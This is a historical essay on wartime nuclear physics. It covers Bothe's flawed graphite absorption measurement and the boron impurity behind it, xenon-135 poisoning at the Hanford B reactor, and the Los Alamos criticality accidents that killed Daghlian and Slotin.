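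They measured the diffusion length, L, which indicates how far slow neutrons spread through a material before its nuclei absorb them. A neutron wanders from one collision to the next, so it gets further if collisions are rare and absorption is rarer still. The relation is

σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²)

where σₐ is the absorption cross section, σₛ the scattering cross section and N the number of atoms per cubic centimeter. Measuring L therefore gives the absorption, but only to someone who already has a value for the scattering.

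Bothe and Jensen stacked graphite blocks into a ball 110 cm across, put a neutron source in the center, wrapped the ball in rubber and lowered it into a tank of water. The water slowed neutrons that escaped from the graphite and sent some of them back in. To isolate these returning neutrons, they took every reading twice, once with cadmium around the ball to block them and once without, and subtracted. In one series the difference was 5,030 counts at a detector 6 cm from the center and 6,668 at a detector 50 cm from the center. Over several series the outer detector averaged 1.36 times as many as the inner one. If the graphite had absorbed as little as Heisenberg assumed, more neutrons would have reached the inner detector and the ratio would have been about 1.11.

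A ratio of 1.36 corresponds to a diffusion length of 36 cm, give or take 2 cm, where Heisenberg's figures implied 61 cm. The graphite's density gives an N of about 8.4 × 10²². Bothe took the scattering cross section as 4 barns, as Heisenberg had. The rounded numbers give

σₐ = 1 / (3 × (8.4 × 10²²)² × 4 × 10⁻²⁴ × 36²) ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻²⁷ cm²

or about 9 millibarns. Park and colleagues put Bothe's value at 9.2.

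That figure included absorption by any impurities in the graphite. To find their share, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kg of the graphite, pressed the 3.3 g of ash into a disk and measured how many neutrons the disk stopped. It stopped about 7%, but should have stopped about 25% if impurities had caused all the extra absorption. The ash therefore accounted for only about 1.7 millibarns, which left 7.5 ± 1 for the carbon itself, a range that included Höcker's limit of 7.8. Bothe concluded that even carbon free of all mineral impurities could hardly serve as a moderator without enriched uranium.

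Modern data give a different breakdown of the same measurement:

| | Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | Modern values |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering cross section of carbon (barns) | 4 | 4.93 |
| Absorption by the graphite (millibarns) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Share due to impurities (millibarns) | 1.7 | about 4.5 |
| Share due to carbon (millibarns) | 7.5 | 3.15 |

Bothe's figure for carbon was more than twice the correct value. About a third of the excess came from the scattering value he had borrowed. The rest came from an impurity in the graphite that was missing from the ash.

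### Where the boron went

The impurity was boron, which absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as strongly as carbon does. Seven boron atoms among a million carbon atoms add about 4.3 millibarns, more than the carbon's own absorption.

Bothe had considered boron and had good reasons to rule it out. The spectroscopist Hermann Schüler had looked for it in an earlier graphite sample and found none. Calcium and the other elements chemists had identified in the ash were enough to explain the ash's neutron absorption. The manufacturer had also already heated the graphite to well over 2,000°C, so anything that survived the furnace should have stayed in the ash when Bothe burned the graphite at about 700°C.

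That last argument holds for a substance that only evaporates. Boron goes into the furnace mostly as boron carbide. The carbide breaks down at about the temperature at which carbon turns into graphite, and single boron atoms become trapped in the growing crystals. When the graphite later burns, this boron burns with it and escapes as oxide vapor. Chemists had announced one such oxide, boron monoxide, only three months before the experiment, and did not work out the whole mechanism until the 1950s.

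Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, tested the graphite itself rather than its ash. He powdered some of the Siemens graphite, vaporized it in an electric arc and looked for boron's spectral lines. In April 1941 he could say only that it contained between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million. About 9 would have explained the gap between Bothe's result and Heisenberg's estimate. Hanle suggested that part of the boron had escaped as boron monoxide during the burning. He did not narrow the range to between 6 and 8 until March 1942, because he needed boron-free carbon for comparison. He had been making it from sugar, but the sugar ran out and the next batches contained boron.

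Park and colleagues ran a computer simulation of graphite with the impurities Hanle had found, 7 boron atoms and 0.1 cadmium atoms per million. The simulated graphite had an absorption cross section of 7.72 millibarns. Bothe's raw measurement, recalculated with the modern scattering value, gives 7.68 millibarns. So Bothe had measured the graphite accurately, and Hanle had correctly identified its impurities.

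Simple arithmetic rules out Heisenberg's explanation. Because air is so thin, a cubic centimeter of it absorbs only about a quarter as many slow neutrons as a cubic centimeter of pure graphite, so a gap between two blocks absorbs less than the graphite it displaces. About 25% of the volume of manufactured graphite is pores, and filling all of them with air would add only about 0.2 millibarns to the absorption. (Fermi's group thought the air in their pile worth removing because their whole surplus was a few percent.) Park and colleagues also rightly reject the air gaps, but their argument understates the case. They argue that 1% air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns. That figure is correct only for 1% by weight, and that much air would fill about 14 times the ball's volume.

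### The same puzzle at Columbia

American physicists had started from much the same position. In July 1939 Leo Szilard wrote to Fermi that they should perhaps favor heavy water until they had reliable information about carbon. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at Columbia University and got 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value. Park and colleagues think this was almost certainly luck. The two men had used ordinary commercial graphite, which absorbs more than 5 millibarns, and flaws in the method had lowered the result. The American figure was therefore wrong, as the German one was, but it made graphite look promising. By June, according to Smyth, the Columbia group had concluded that graphite and uranium were probably the easiest route to a chain reaction.

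The Americans used a scattering cross section of 4.1 barns, measured at Columbia in 1935. The Germans had rounded the same figure to 4. A laboratory in Cambridge, England, had published 4.8, which was closer to the true value.

In early January 1941, about two weeks before Bothe and Jensen reported, Fermi measured the neutron absorption of ash from graphite made by the Speer company. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, had already found boron in the graphite by spectroscopy, enough to give an absorption cross-section of 1.22 millibarns, but Fermi measured only 0.53 millibarns for the ash.

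Szilard wrote to MacPherson on January 17 that boron oxide might be escaping with the carbon dioxide as the graphite burned, and that perhaps only a third of the boron stayed in the ash. MacPherson answered that "for theoretical reasons" any such loss would be small, much as Bothe had reasoned. Szilard kept sending the manufacturers ideas for detecting and removing boron. National Carbon finally told him that boron-free graphite would take more research than the company was willing to do.

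Fermi and Bothe got nearly the same low reading from their ash measurements, but they had different expectations. Fermi's reading contradicted MacPherson's earlier finding of boron. Bothe's seemed to confirm what he already believed, because Schüler had found no boron.

A better raw material solved the American problem. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, the carbon left after heating coal or oil. While trying to make electrodes that conducted better, Speer had discovered that petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery in Pennsylvania contained unusually little boron. Norman Hilberry and Samuel Allison, two physicists working on the American project, visited the firm in the winter of 1941–42 and asked it to stop using some additives that reintroduced impurities. This halved the yield. In May 1942 a test pile built with the new graphite reached a k of 0.995.

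Hilberry then went to National Carbon, a much larger firm, and offered it an X priority, the highest rating in the war economy. No graphite order had ever rated above a C. Within a week the War Production Board had taken over the company's capacity. National Carbon's staff raised the furnace temperature from about 2,400°C to 3,000°C and doubled the heating time. They machined the graphite dry and had the workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. The product was AGOT graphite, the purest grade in Chicago Pile-1.

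| Graphite | Absorption as measured in wartime (millibarns) | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities as equivalent boron, corrected (parts per million by weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon AGX | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite DCC | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer, from Kendall coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, from Kendall coke | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

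Every American grade that Fermi considered was cleaner than the best graphite in Germany. Changing the coke cut neutron absorption by about 1.0 millibarn (from AGX to Speer), and hotter furnaces cut it by another 0.4 millibarn. Heat removes calcium, iron and sulfur but very little boron, so a manufacturer has to start with coke that contains hardly any boron.

### The army's choice

Germany had no Kendall coke. Siemens Plania made its best electrographite from imported American petroleum coke until shipments stopped in January 1940, and during the war it increasingly had to use coke made from coal. The steel and aluminum industries were also short of coke.

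In December 1941, with the German army in trouble outside Moscow, the Army Ordnance Office reviewed its research. Reed recounts that its research chief, Erich Schumann, wrote to the uranium institutes on 5 December that their work could be justified only if it was certain to produce an application in the foreseeable future. The army's own review, *Energy Production from Uranium*, followed in February 1942 and ruled out a carbon reactor based on Bothe's figure of 7.5 millibarns. It added that the graphite had later been found to contain a little boron, so the true value for carbon was probably lower. The recommendation stayed the same because the review considered purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce.

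So the army knew that Bothe's figure for carbon was probably wrong, and it rejected graphite anyway. Walker had already argued in 1990 that Army Ordnance took Hanle's result fully into account and chose heavy water because of cost and supply. Heisenberg had shown that a graphite reactor would need far more uranium and moderator than a heavy-water one. Several German scientists were experts in heavy water, and Germany had occupied Norway, where Norsk Hydro ran the only plant that produced it. The plant had made about 20 liters a year. The Germans had ordered it to make a ton, and the army predicted four or five tons in its report.

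The army handed the project back to the civilian Reich Research Council, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water, but they never received the planned quantities. Time, relying on Heisenberg's account, reported that commandos and bombers put the Norwegian plant out of action when it had produced only two tons. The last German attempt at a reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch in 1945, did not go critical. Physics Today's *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* describes its 664 uranium cubes hanging in a tank of heavy water surrounded by a wall of graphite.

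### Could a reactor have run on Bothe's graphite?

Lothar Koester (1980), in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944*, called Bothe's experiment flawless and argued that a reactor with "Bothe" graphite would have been possible. If so, the army turned down an option that could have worked. Park and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite conclusion, because the dimensions it gives would have made the reactor impractically larger than Chicago Pile-1.

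The Chicago test columns show roughly how both can be right. Replacing Speer graphite with AGOT lowered the absorption by about 0.4 millibarns and raised k-infinity for uranium oxide from 1.032 to 1.039. If the effect is proportional, Siemens graphite would have lowered k-infinity for an oxide lattice to about 0.98, too low to sustain a chain reaction at any size. The best metal lattice would have dropped from 1.07 to between 1.00 and 1.01. By Fermi and Szilard's formula, a pile with that lattice would have needed a radius of at least eight meters, which means at least twelve times the volume of Chicago Pile-1 and hundreds of tons of uranium metal. Using less graphite per ton of uranium might have recovered some of the loss, but the uranium cubes at Haigerloch weighed only about a ton and a half in total.

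Other historians still describe the measurement as an error with large consequences. Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, calls the experiment well designed but corrupted by impurities that nobody had appreciated, and argues that the resulting decision set the German program back irreparably. The value for carbon was wrong, but the claim about its consequences is harder to sustain, because the army's report discounted the value and still rejected graphite for lack of a purer supply. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had started an aggressive program by about mid-1940. Bothe and Jensen reported half a year after that, so if this estimate is correct, their measurement cannot have prevented a German bomb.

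### What the wrong constant changed

If Bothe had used the modern scattering value but still relied on the ash analysis, he would have put carbon at about 6 millibarns, well under Höcker's limit. He got 6.4 when he published the work in 1944 with a scattering value of 4.5 barns. But his 1941 report used a stricter limit, Heisenberg's calculation that a reactor would only just work at 3 millibarns, and 6 would still have been too high. AGOT graphite, at 5.0 by wartime reckoning, would also have been too high, yet Chicago Pile-1 ran on AGOT and less pure grades. The theoretical flaw Heisenberg mentioned in 1947 is therefore a better explanation than the air gaps he blamed twenty years later.

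The Americans used nearly the same wrong scattering value, but it did them little harm. It inflated the absorption of every graphite by about a fifth, which left the ranking of the grades unchanged. They then tested graphite and uranium together in the exponential experiments, a step Bothe had proposed in June 1940. His January 1941 experiment contained no uranium, so whether graphite would work in a reactor had to be calculated from the result. The wrong scattering value, the overlooked boron and Heisenberg's pessimistic limit all biased that calculation against graphite.

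Hanle in Germany and Szilard in the United States both doubted that analyzing the ash was a reliable test of graphite's purity. Hanle sent his reports to the army, which passed papers on only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard of the result directly. Szilard could take his doubts to Fermi, the manufacturers and the project's funders, but this still produced no purer graphite in 1941. Getting it required a lucky find in Pennsylvania, a test pile with a multiplication factor close to 1, and a government willing to commandeer a factory.

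Nobody in Germany seems to have even asked the manufacturer for purer graphite. The former director of Siemens Plania wrote to Heisenberg in September 1947 that his firm could have supplied purer electrographite for research at any time. He probably had hotter furnaces in mind, which would have left most of the boron in the graphite. Heisenberg replied that supplying purer graphite would probably have been possible if the authorities had been interested enough to look into it.

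## Xenon at the Hanford B reactor, 1944

While the German physicists waited for heavy water, the United States put its purified graphite into reactors large enough to make plutonium for bombs. The chemical company DuPont built three of these reactors, then called piles, at Hanford, Washington, from a design by Eugene Wigner's group in Chicago. DOE's *B Reactor* describes the first as a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminum tubes running through it. Water from the Columbia River flowed through the tubes to cool the uranium slugs inside. The design power was 250 megawatts, 250 times that of the air-cooled pile at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and more than a million times the 200 watts at which Fermi had run Chicago Pile-1.

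The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the bomb project, recorded the start-up in its official history. Crews began loading uranium on September 13, 1944, and had a chain reaction with 400 tubes full and no water in the pile. Water absorbs neutrons, so with the cooling on they needed about 834 tubes. They stopped at 901 and began raising the power late on September 26. At 1:40 the next morning it reached 9 megawatts. (Roger Rohrbacher, a Hanford veteran, remembers 50 or 100 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*.)

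Then the pile began to lose reactivity. The operators compensated by withdrawing the control rods until they were fully out, and by that evening the chain reaction had stopped. Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's technical director for the project, plotted the decline overnight and thought it looked like radioactive decay. He left his notes at the reactor. Hours later the pile recovered, although nobody had added any uranium. The operators started it again, and the power fell again.

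The physicist John Wheeler, who was at Hanford for the start-up, suspected a fission product. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview* (1986), Babcock, the physical chemist who directed DuPont's reactor physicists, recalls how they identified it. The delay suggested a parent substance that absorbed few neutrons and a daughter that absorbed many, with half-lives of hours. Wheeler picked three candidate pairs, and three small teams each calculated how the reactivity would fall with one of them. Babcock's team, which finished last with help from the other two, had iodine-135 and xenon-135, and the calculated curve for that pair ran through the measured points.

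Physicists had known about this xenon isotope for years, but nobody had measured how strongly it absorbed neutrons. In 1940, Emilio Segrè and Chien-Shiung Wu reported a xenon isotope with a half-life of 9.4 hours, according to the FRIB Nuclear Data Group's *Discovery of Nuclides Project*. According to a 1965 letter in Physics Today, Wu held back their fuller paper until 1945 because it dealt with fission, and Segrè mentioned the work to Fermi after the Hanford shutdown.

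### From iodine to xenon

About 6% of fissions produce tellurium-135, which turns into iodine-135 within a minute or so. The iodine has a half-life of 6.57 hours and hardly absorbs neutrons. It decays into xenon-135, which has a half-life of 9.10 hours and, by DOE's figures, an absorption cross section of 2.6 million barns. Another 0.3% of fissions produce the xenon directly. If I and X are the numbers of iodine and xenon nuclei in a cubic centimeter, then

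dI/dt = γ_I F − λ_I I

dX/dt = γ_X F + λ_I I − λ_X X − σφX

where F is the number of fissions per second, γ_I and γ_X are the shares of fissions that produce each substance, λ_I and λ_X are their decay rates, σ is xenon's absorption cross section and φ is the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a square centimeter each second. The last two terms are the two ways of removing xenon: it decays, or it absorbs a neutron and becomes a different isotope.

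After a day or two at constant power, production and removal balance:

X = (γ_I + γ_X) F / (λ_X + σφ)

The fission rate is proportional to the flux. At low flux, decay removes most of the xenon, so doubling the flux doubles both the amount of xenon and the share of neutrons it absorbs. At high flux, neutrons destroy xenon almost as fast as it forms, and the share levels off. Decay and neutron absorption remove xenon at equal rates when the flux is about 8 × 10¹².

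Hanford's staff later had a working formula for this. Erkman, in *Notes on Xenon Reactivity Effects in Hanford Reactors*, quotes it for a fully loaded pile at P megawatts:

reactivity lost = 4.43 P / (1 + 0.00399 P)

The result is in inhours. One inhour is the reactivity that gives a reactor a period of one hour, about 0.0024%. At 250 megawatts the loss of reactivity is 554 inhours, or 1.3%, which is twice the reactivity needed to go from critical to prompt critical.

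Chicago Pile-1 could not have shown xenon's effect. The formula, scaled down for the pile's smaller amount of uranium, gives a loss of about one ten-millionth at 200 watts, even if Fermi had held that power for days instead of 45 minutes. The changes in air pressure that the operators corrected for had an effect about fifty times larger.

Xenon also makes a powerful reactor difficult to restart. After a shutdown, iodine keeps decaying into xenon, but no neutrons remain to destroy it, so xenon builds up for about ten hours before it declines. When a pile full of xenon gains power, the neutrons burn off the xenon, which raises the power further. HyperPhysics' *Xenon Poisoning* lists this effect among the causes of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

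### What Wheeler had expected

Wheeler had worried about fission products well before the start-up. By Babcock's account, he calculated that the design could tolerate them as long as none had a cross section above about 150,000 barns. The largest then known was about 50,000, so the limit looked comfortable. The Hanford measurements put xenon-135's cross section at about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the old record and 23 times Wheeler's limit. A substance with xenon's yield and half-life but a cross section right at the limit would have lowered a Hanford pile's multiplication factor by a little over 0.1% at full power.

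The Oak Ridge pile offered a chance to find the absorber early. Wheeler and Babcock went there to ask whether the pile lost reactivity after it started up and regained it after a shutdown. They got no usable answer, because the operators had not thought the measurement important and had not calibrated their instruments for it. Babcock believed he had the authority to insist, but he needed the operators' goodwill, so he let the matter drop. More than forty years later, he still did not know whether that had been the right decision.

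The xenon effect was probably large enough to detect at Oak Ridge. At 1 megawatt, even a pile of Hanford's size would have lost about 4 inhours to xenon, and the smaller Oak Ridge pile would have lost several times more. Fermi's crew had worked with changes of a quarter of an inhour in 1942, so a careful experiment should have found the loss. Leona Marshall, a physicist who was present at the start-up, remembered that the Oak Ridge pile had shown odd behavior that a poison might have caused, but that nobody could prove it.

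The Manhattan District's history argues that an even stronger absorber than xenon would have shown up in the experimental piles, and that the designers would then have allowed for it. The physics supports the first claim, since at low power the reactivity loss grows in proportion to the absorber's cross section, though someone would still have had to look for the loss.

### Where the 504 tubes came from

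Wigner's design had 1,500 tubes, but DuPont built the pile with 2,004. In the popular story, stubborn engineers overruled confident physicists. *Xenon Poisoning*, an online history of the bomb project, says DuPont added the extra tubes although some scientists complained of its "excessive caution". *The Control Room* credits the extra tubes to George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, and reproduces a verse by his colleagues in which he demands "stuff to spare" because "the longhairs may have missed".

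Babcock remembered the decision as more calculated. The pile had only a small surplus of neutrons, and construction kept reducing it. Engineers added holes for instruments and enlarged the safety rods, and the tubes turned out to contain slightly more aluminum than planned. Wheeler urged Babcock to raise the matter, and one Saturday afternoon Babcock and Graves took it to DuPont's manufacturing managers. The managers were only half convinced, because the shield blocks the tubes had to pass through were ready to ship, and nobody could have drilled them at Hanford. They agreed to the change after learning that it would delay the work by about a week.

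Weinberg (2004), who had worked on the design with Wigner, gives a different reason for the original 1,500 tubes in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*. Uranium was so scarce in the spring of 1942 that Arthur Compton allowed them only 200 tons, enough for 1,500 tubes. More was available by the time DuPont arrived. Weinberg had heard from Volney Wilson, who was present, that Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004 tubes, and from Wheeler that Graves made the decision. Rohrbacher had heard instead that Fermi insisted 1,500 were enough.

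Bankoff (2004), another veteran of the project, responded in a letter published under the same title. He credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work, with requiring one-third extra capacity, as chemical engineers normally did. That fits the 504 extra tubes, which are about a third of 1,500. But Bankoff also took 1,500 to be roughly the calculated minimum for a chain reaction, and the pile needed only 834.

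These recollections date from four to six decades after the event. The earlier documents support Babcock's version. The Manhattan District wrote in 1946 that the designers had recognized early on that fission products might absorb a significant number of neutrons. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952) says that they provided excess reactivity for that purpose, without knowing which isotope would require it. Both were written after the discovery, when it was tempting to claim foresight. Still, Greenewalt was already worried about the margin in early 1943, when it was one percent of k, according to OSTI, the DOE's technical information office. Babcock also said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's and Samuel McNeight's Interview* (1965) that DuPont pressed for as much reactivity as it could get because nobody could be sure of the neutron balance.

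So the caution was informed, and physicists shared it. Wheeler worked in Babcock's group at DuPont. But nobody calculated that xenon would require 504 tubes.

DuPont treated other uncertainties in much the same way. It prepared 152 tons of uranium slugs of a simpler design in case its preferred method of sealing them in aluminum failed. It also tested river water on heated tubes, using steam from five old locomotives. The water looked clean enough to drink, but within about a day it had left a jelly-like film that nearly blocked the flow. The company had to develop a new water treatment before the piles could run.

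### What the extra tubes were worth

Babcock recalled that the pile's total surplus was about 2% and that the extra tubes supplied a tenth of 1%. His figures can be checked against the loading record. After the diagnosis, the crew added uranium in stages and found the power the pile could sustain at each. The values in the last column are calculated from the Hanford xenon formula, scaled to the number of tubes.

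| Tubes loaded | Steady power (megawatts) | Estimated loss to xenon |
|---|---|---|
| 901 | 1.6 | 0.04% |
| 1,003 | 17 | 0.3% |
| 1,128 | 30 | 0.5% |
| 1,300 | 60 | 0.7% |
| 1,500 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 2,004 (forecast) | 216 | 1.2% |

By this estimate, going from 1,500 tubes to 2,004 let the pile overcome nearly 0.4% more reactivity loss from xenon. Calculating from leakage gives a similar answer. The loss through the sides of a cylinder is about M² × (2.405/R)², where M is the migration length and R the effective radius. With the Chicago value of 26 cm for M, and a radius that grows from about 515 to 588 cm, the loss falls by 0.34 percentage points. Babcock's tenth of 1% was therefore too low by a factor of three or four. His 2% was somewhat high, since the same method gives a surplus of about 1.35% for the full pile with water in it.

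The table also shows that the pile could run without the extra tubes. It ran steadily at 90 megawatts with 1,500 tubes for most of November 1944, although Rohrbacher thought it probably would not have operated at all, and Bankoff remembered the power leveling out only at around 1,950 channels. By the Manhattan District's figure of 0.91 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, 90 megawatts would produce about 82 grams a day, compared with 228 at full power. Babcock's guess of no more than 100 grams a day at first was a good one. Three piles limited to 1,500 tubes would together have started out making about as much plutonium as one pile at its design power.

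Output would then have improved. The physicists expected neutrons to destroy boron and other impurities in the pile, and the new plutonium to add fissions. They also proposed fitting more slugs into each tube. The B reactor was fully loaded on December 28. It reached 215 megawatts in mid-January, almost exactly as they had forecast, and 250 megawatts on February 4.

The reserve was large enough partly by luck. The steady loss of reactivity to xenon-135 depends on its cross section multiplied by the reactor's power, so if xenon-135 had absorbed neutrons ten times as strongly, the reactor could have run at only about 22 megawatts with all 2,004 tubes loaded.

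### Controlling the surplus

The uranium added to overcome xenon left a full pile with surplus reactivity when there was no xenon, as at a first start or after a long shutdown. The surplus was enough to take the pile well past prompt critical if someone withdrew the rods too far. The Manhattan District's history calls the piles "much more hazardous" at such times than anyone had contemplated. DuPont had given each pile nine control rods where about three had seemed necessary, and the extra rods turned out to be essential. In the second pile, D, even nine could not hold the reaction down with water in the tubes, so the crew loaded four tubes with neutron-absorbing slugs.

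Losing the cooling water was a greater danger, because the water absorbed neutrons and the pile was more reactive without it. Twenty-nine safety rods hung above each pile for such an emergency. DuPont waited to load the last 500 or so tubes of uranium into the B pile until it had tested the rods in the D pile, which was fully loaded and dry. In that test, 23 of the 29 rods were enough to prevent a chain reaction. The third pile, F, which had purer graphite and uranium, needed 25.

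## Hand-assembled critical experiments at Los Alamos, 1945–1946

Plutonium from Hanford and enriched uranium from Oak Ridge went to Los Alamos, where the bomb designers had to know how much of each would go critical. Physicists found out by putting the material together, often by hand, until it was nearly critical. Between February 1945 and May 1946 they had four excursions that later reviews count as accidents, two of which killed the person doing the experiment.

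### Why the designers needed measurements

The designers still had poor values for the constants in their theory. The number of neutrons released per fission affects criticality more than any other constant, but when the laboratory opened in April 1943, nobody knew that number for plutonium, or for uranium-235 split by fast neutrons. Robert Serber, whose lectures introduced new staff to the physics of the bomb, told them that the critical masses "will have to be determined by actual test".

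Physicists could already calculate the critical mass of simple shapes fairly well. By early 1943 they had estimated it at 60 kg for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 and 15 kg for a sphere wrapped in natural uranium; the modern values are about 46 kg and between 16 and 17 kg. But the experimenters worked with stacks of cubes and nested half-shells, often inside a reflector, a layer of material that sends escaping neutrons back. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems*, note that nobody at the time could calculate such arrangements accurately.

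Measurements began as soon as metal was available. In late 1944 one group had a hollow uranium sphere 1.5 inches across that weighed 525 grams. They enlarged it in steps as more metal arrived, and by April 1945 it was 4.5 inches across and weighed 14 or 15 kg. At each size they measured how much the sphere multiplied the neutrons from a source. The wartime reports don't give a bare critical mass based on these figures, so Hutchinson and colleagues estimated it by extending the line of 1/M, the inverse of the multiplication, to zero. Estimates from the small spheres scatter widely, as expected so far from critical. The largest sphere gives 50.8 ± 2.5 kg, about a tenth above the modern value. The first plutonium sphere weighed only about 100 grams and multiplied its source neutrons by 1.197.

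Otto Frisch's group worked with uranium hydride pressed into plastic cubes, which needed less uranium to become critical because the hydrogen slowed the neutrons. The group built machines for many of these experiments. In one, a tray slid the fuel into a reflector of beryllium oxide bricks, some of which stood on a movable platform. In another, compressed air raised the lower half of the assembly into the upper half. If the neutron count passed a set limit, the machine automatically pulled the parts away, an emergency shutdown known as a scram. The laboratory therefore had assembly machines with automatic shutdown before anyone died. But the operators stayed in the same room, and the group built some of the beryllium oxide assemblies by hand with no safety features.

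### The Dragon

Frisch's group also used the hydride cubes in the falling-slug experiment, which made an assembly prompt critical for an instant. Richard Feynman compared the experiment to tickling the tail of a dragon, and it became known as the Dragon. On January 18, 1945, the Dragon probably became the first reactor to pass prompt critical. The burst warmed the material by a thousandth of a degree.

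Each burst ended when the slug fell out the other side of the assembly, whereas heat ends most excursions. The size of a burst depended on how the group had stacked the material and how many neutrons were present when the slug arrived. Bursts in quick succession grew larger because each left extra neutrons for the next.

The group made the bursts steadily bigger until February 11, when a burst of about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions, some 30,000 times the first and more than they had expected, damaged the cubes. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reports that some observers thought the slug had swollen enough to stick in the hole, a failure Frisch's group had considered in advance. Malenfant puts the exposures at less than 25 rep (an older unit close to the rad), far below a dangerous dose. The physicists had deliberately entered the most dangerous region of reactor physics,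 but they had a good theory, a slug that fell out by itself, and a wall in case they were wrong.

### Water in the box

The next accident, on June 6, 1945, began with a much less risky plan. A group wanted to find the critical mass of uranium metal surrounded by hydrogen-rich material. They packed 35.4 kg of enriched uranium cubes into a plastic box, stood it in a tank and let in water to act as a reflector. The assembly went critical before the water had covered the box.

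Water leaked into the box and seeped between the cubes, where it slowed neutrons as well as reflecting them. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, later calculations for similar shells of uranium showed that filling half-millimeter gaps with water raises k by about 0.02, and filling one-millimeter gaps raises it by about 0.04. An increase of 0.04 is about six times the difference between critical and prompt critical in uranium.

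There was no scram, and the valve that drained the tank was 15 feet from the one that filled it. The reaction lasted 5 or 10 seconds, until boiling and the falling water level stopped it. It produced 3 to 4 × 10¹⁶ fissions, enough to raise the metal's average temperature by more than 200°C. Two people received 66 rep each, and a third received 7.4. The group used the same uranium again three days later. Nobody called the event a criticality accident at the time.

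### Daghlian, August 21, 1945

The plutonium core in both fatal accidents was a nickel-plated 6.2 kg sphere in two halves. It was well below critical by itself. Six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working at night, building a reflector around the core from 4.4 kg tungsten carbide bricks. He was alone except for an Army guard, who sat about 12 feet away and took no part.

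Judging by their weight, Daghlian had stacked more than fifty bricks. He was moving the last one over the top when the neutron counters showed that it would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew his hand back, the brick slipped and landed on the center of the stack, the worst place for it. He pushed it off and took the stack apart by hand.

McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the excursion produced about 10¹⁶ fissions and gave Daghlian a dose of 510 rem, around the level that kills most people without treatment. The guard received about 50 rem. No instrument recorded the reactivity, but they calculate that if the brick took the assembly no more than 15 cents (0.15 dollars) past prompt critical, it must have stayed in place for several seconds to produce that many fissions. In October the laboratory repeated the experiment to measure the dose. The rerun produced about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions,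 although it never went more than 60 cents above critical, well short of prompt critical. Daghlian lived for 28 days by their count, or 25 according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Accidents* (2014).

### Slotin, May 21, 1946

Nine months later Louis Slotin, by then head of the critical assembly group, was about to leave for the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. The physicist Raemer Schreiber had come to the laboratory that afternoon to check parts for the same tests. A week later Schreiber wrote a report, which Malenfant reprints.

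Alvin Graves, who was going to do experiments while Slotin was away, asked for a demonstration. Slotin first said he lacked the materials, then remembered that the plutonium cores for Bikini were in the room and offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes". Schreiber said he would leave if Slotin did it that quickly, but would stay if he took half an hour. Schreiber was joking, since everyone trusted Slotin's judgment.

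Slotin set the core in a thick half-shell of beryllium and lowered a second half-shell over it. He held the upper shell with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge rested on the lower shell and the opposite edge on the blade of a screwdriver in his right hand. Schreiber had gone back to his own work. Two or three minutes after the start, he heard something, turned, and saw a blue flash around the beryllium as a wave of heat reached him. The screwdriver had slipped and the upper shell had closed over the core, and Slotin flipped the shell off.

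Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later, aged 35. Graves received about 360 rem, recovered after several weeks, and later directed American nuclear weapons tests. The other six people received about 250, 160, 110, 65, 47 and 37 rem. The excursion produced only about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, less than a third as many as Daghlian's, and released enough energy to bring a cup of water to the boil.

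Oettingen (2018), in *Criticality analysis of the Louis Slotin accident*, rebuilt the scene in a computer model that included the table, the walls and the bodies of the three men nearest the core. These are the results with one of the two sets of nuclear data he used:

| Configuration | k-effective |
|---|---|
| Core in the lower shell, upper shell removed | 0.851 |
| Upper shell closed, Slotin absent | 1.0002 |
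| Prompt critical | 1.0021 |
| Upper shell closed, Slotin's hand on it | 1.0023 |

In the model, the assembly went critical with the upper shell still open by 0.28 or 0.29 degrees. For a shell 22.8 cm across, that is a gap of about 1.1 mm at the screwdriver. Closing nearly all of that gap took the assembly from critical to prompt critical, so Slotin was using the thickness of a screwdriver blade to control a full dollar of reactivity.

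Slotin's own body supplied about as much, raising k by 0.0021, because flesh is mostly water, which reflects and slows neutrons. More than half of that increase came from the hand on top of the shell. With nobody beside it, the closed assembly would have been barely above critical. By the period formula, its power would have taken roughly one to three minutes to grow by a factor of e, so an operator in another building could have brought it under control.

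The absolute values are somewhat uncertain because nobody knows the exact makeup of the core. Oettingen adjusted its plutonium-240 content until the model reproduced the excess reactivity in the Los Alamos review, about 10 cents above prompt critical, so the model cannot confirm that figure. The estimate of the body's effect is more reliable because it is a difference between two runs and was nearly the same with both sets of data.

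### What stopped the reaction

Slotin's quick reaction probably limited everyone's dose, but he could not have stopped the initial burst. In plain metal, a neutron lives for about a hundred-millionth of a second. By the period formula, power in plutonium at 10 cents above prompt critical grows by a factor of e in about 50 microseconds. The beryllium would have lengthened that time somewhat, but the power would still have grown faster than he could move his hand.

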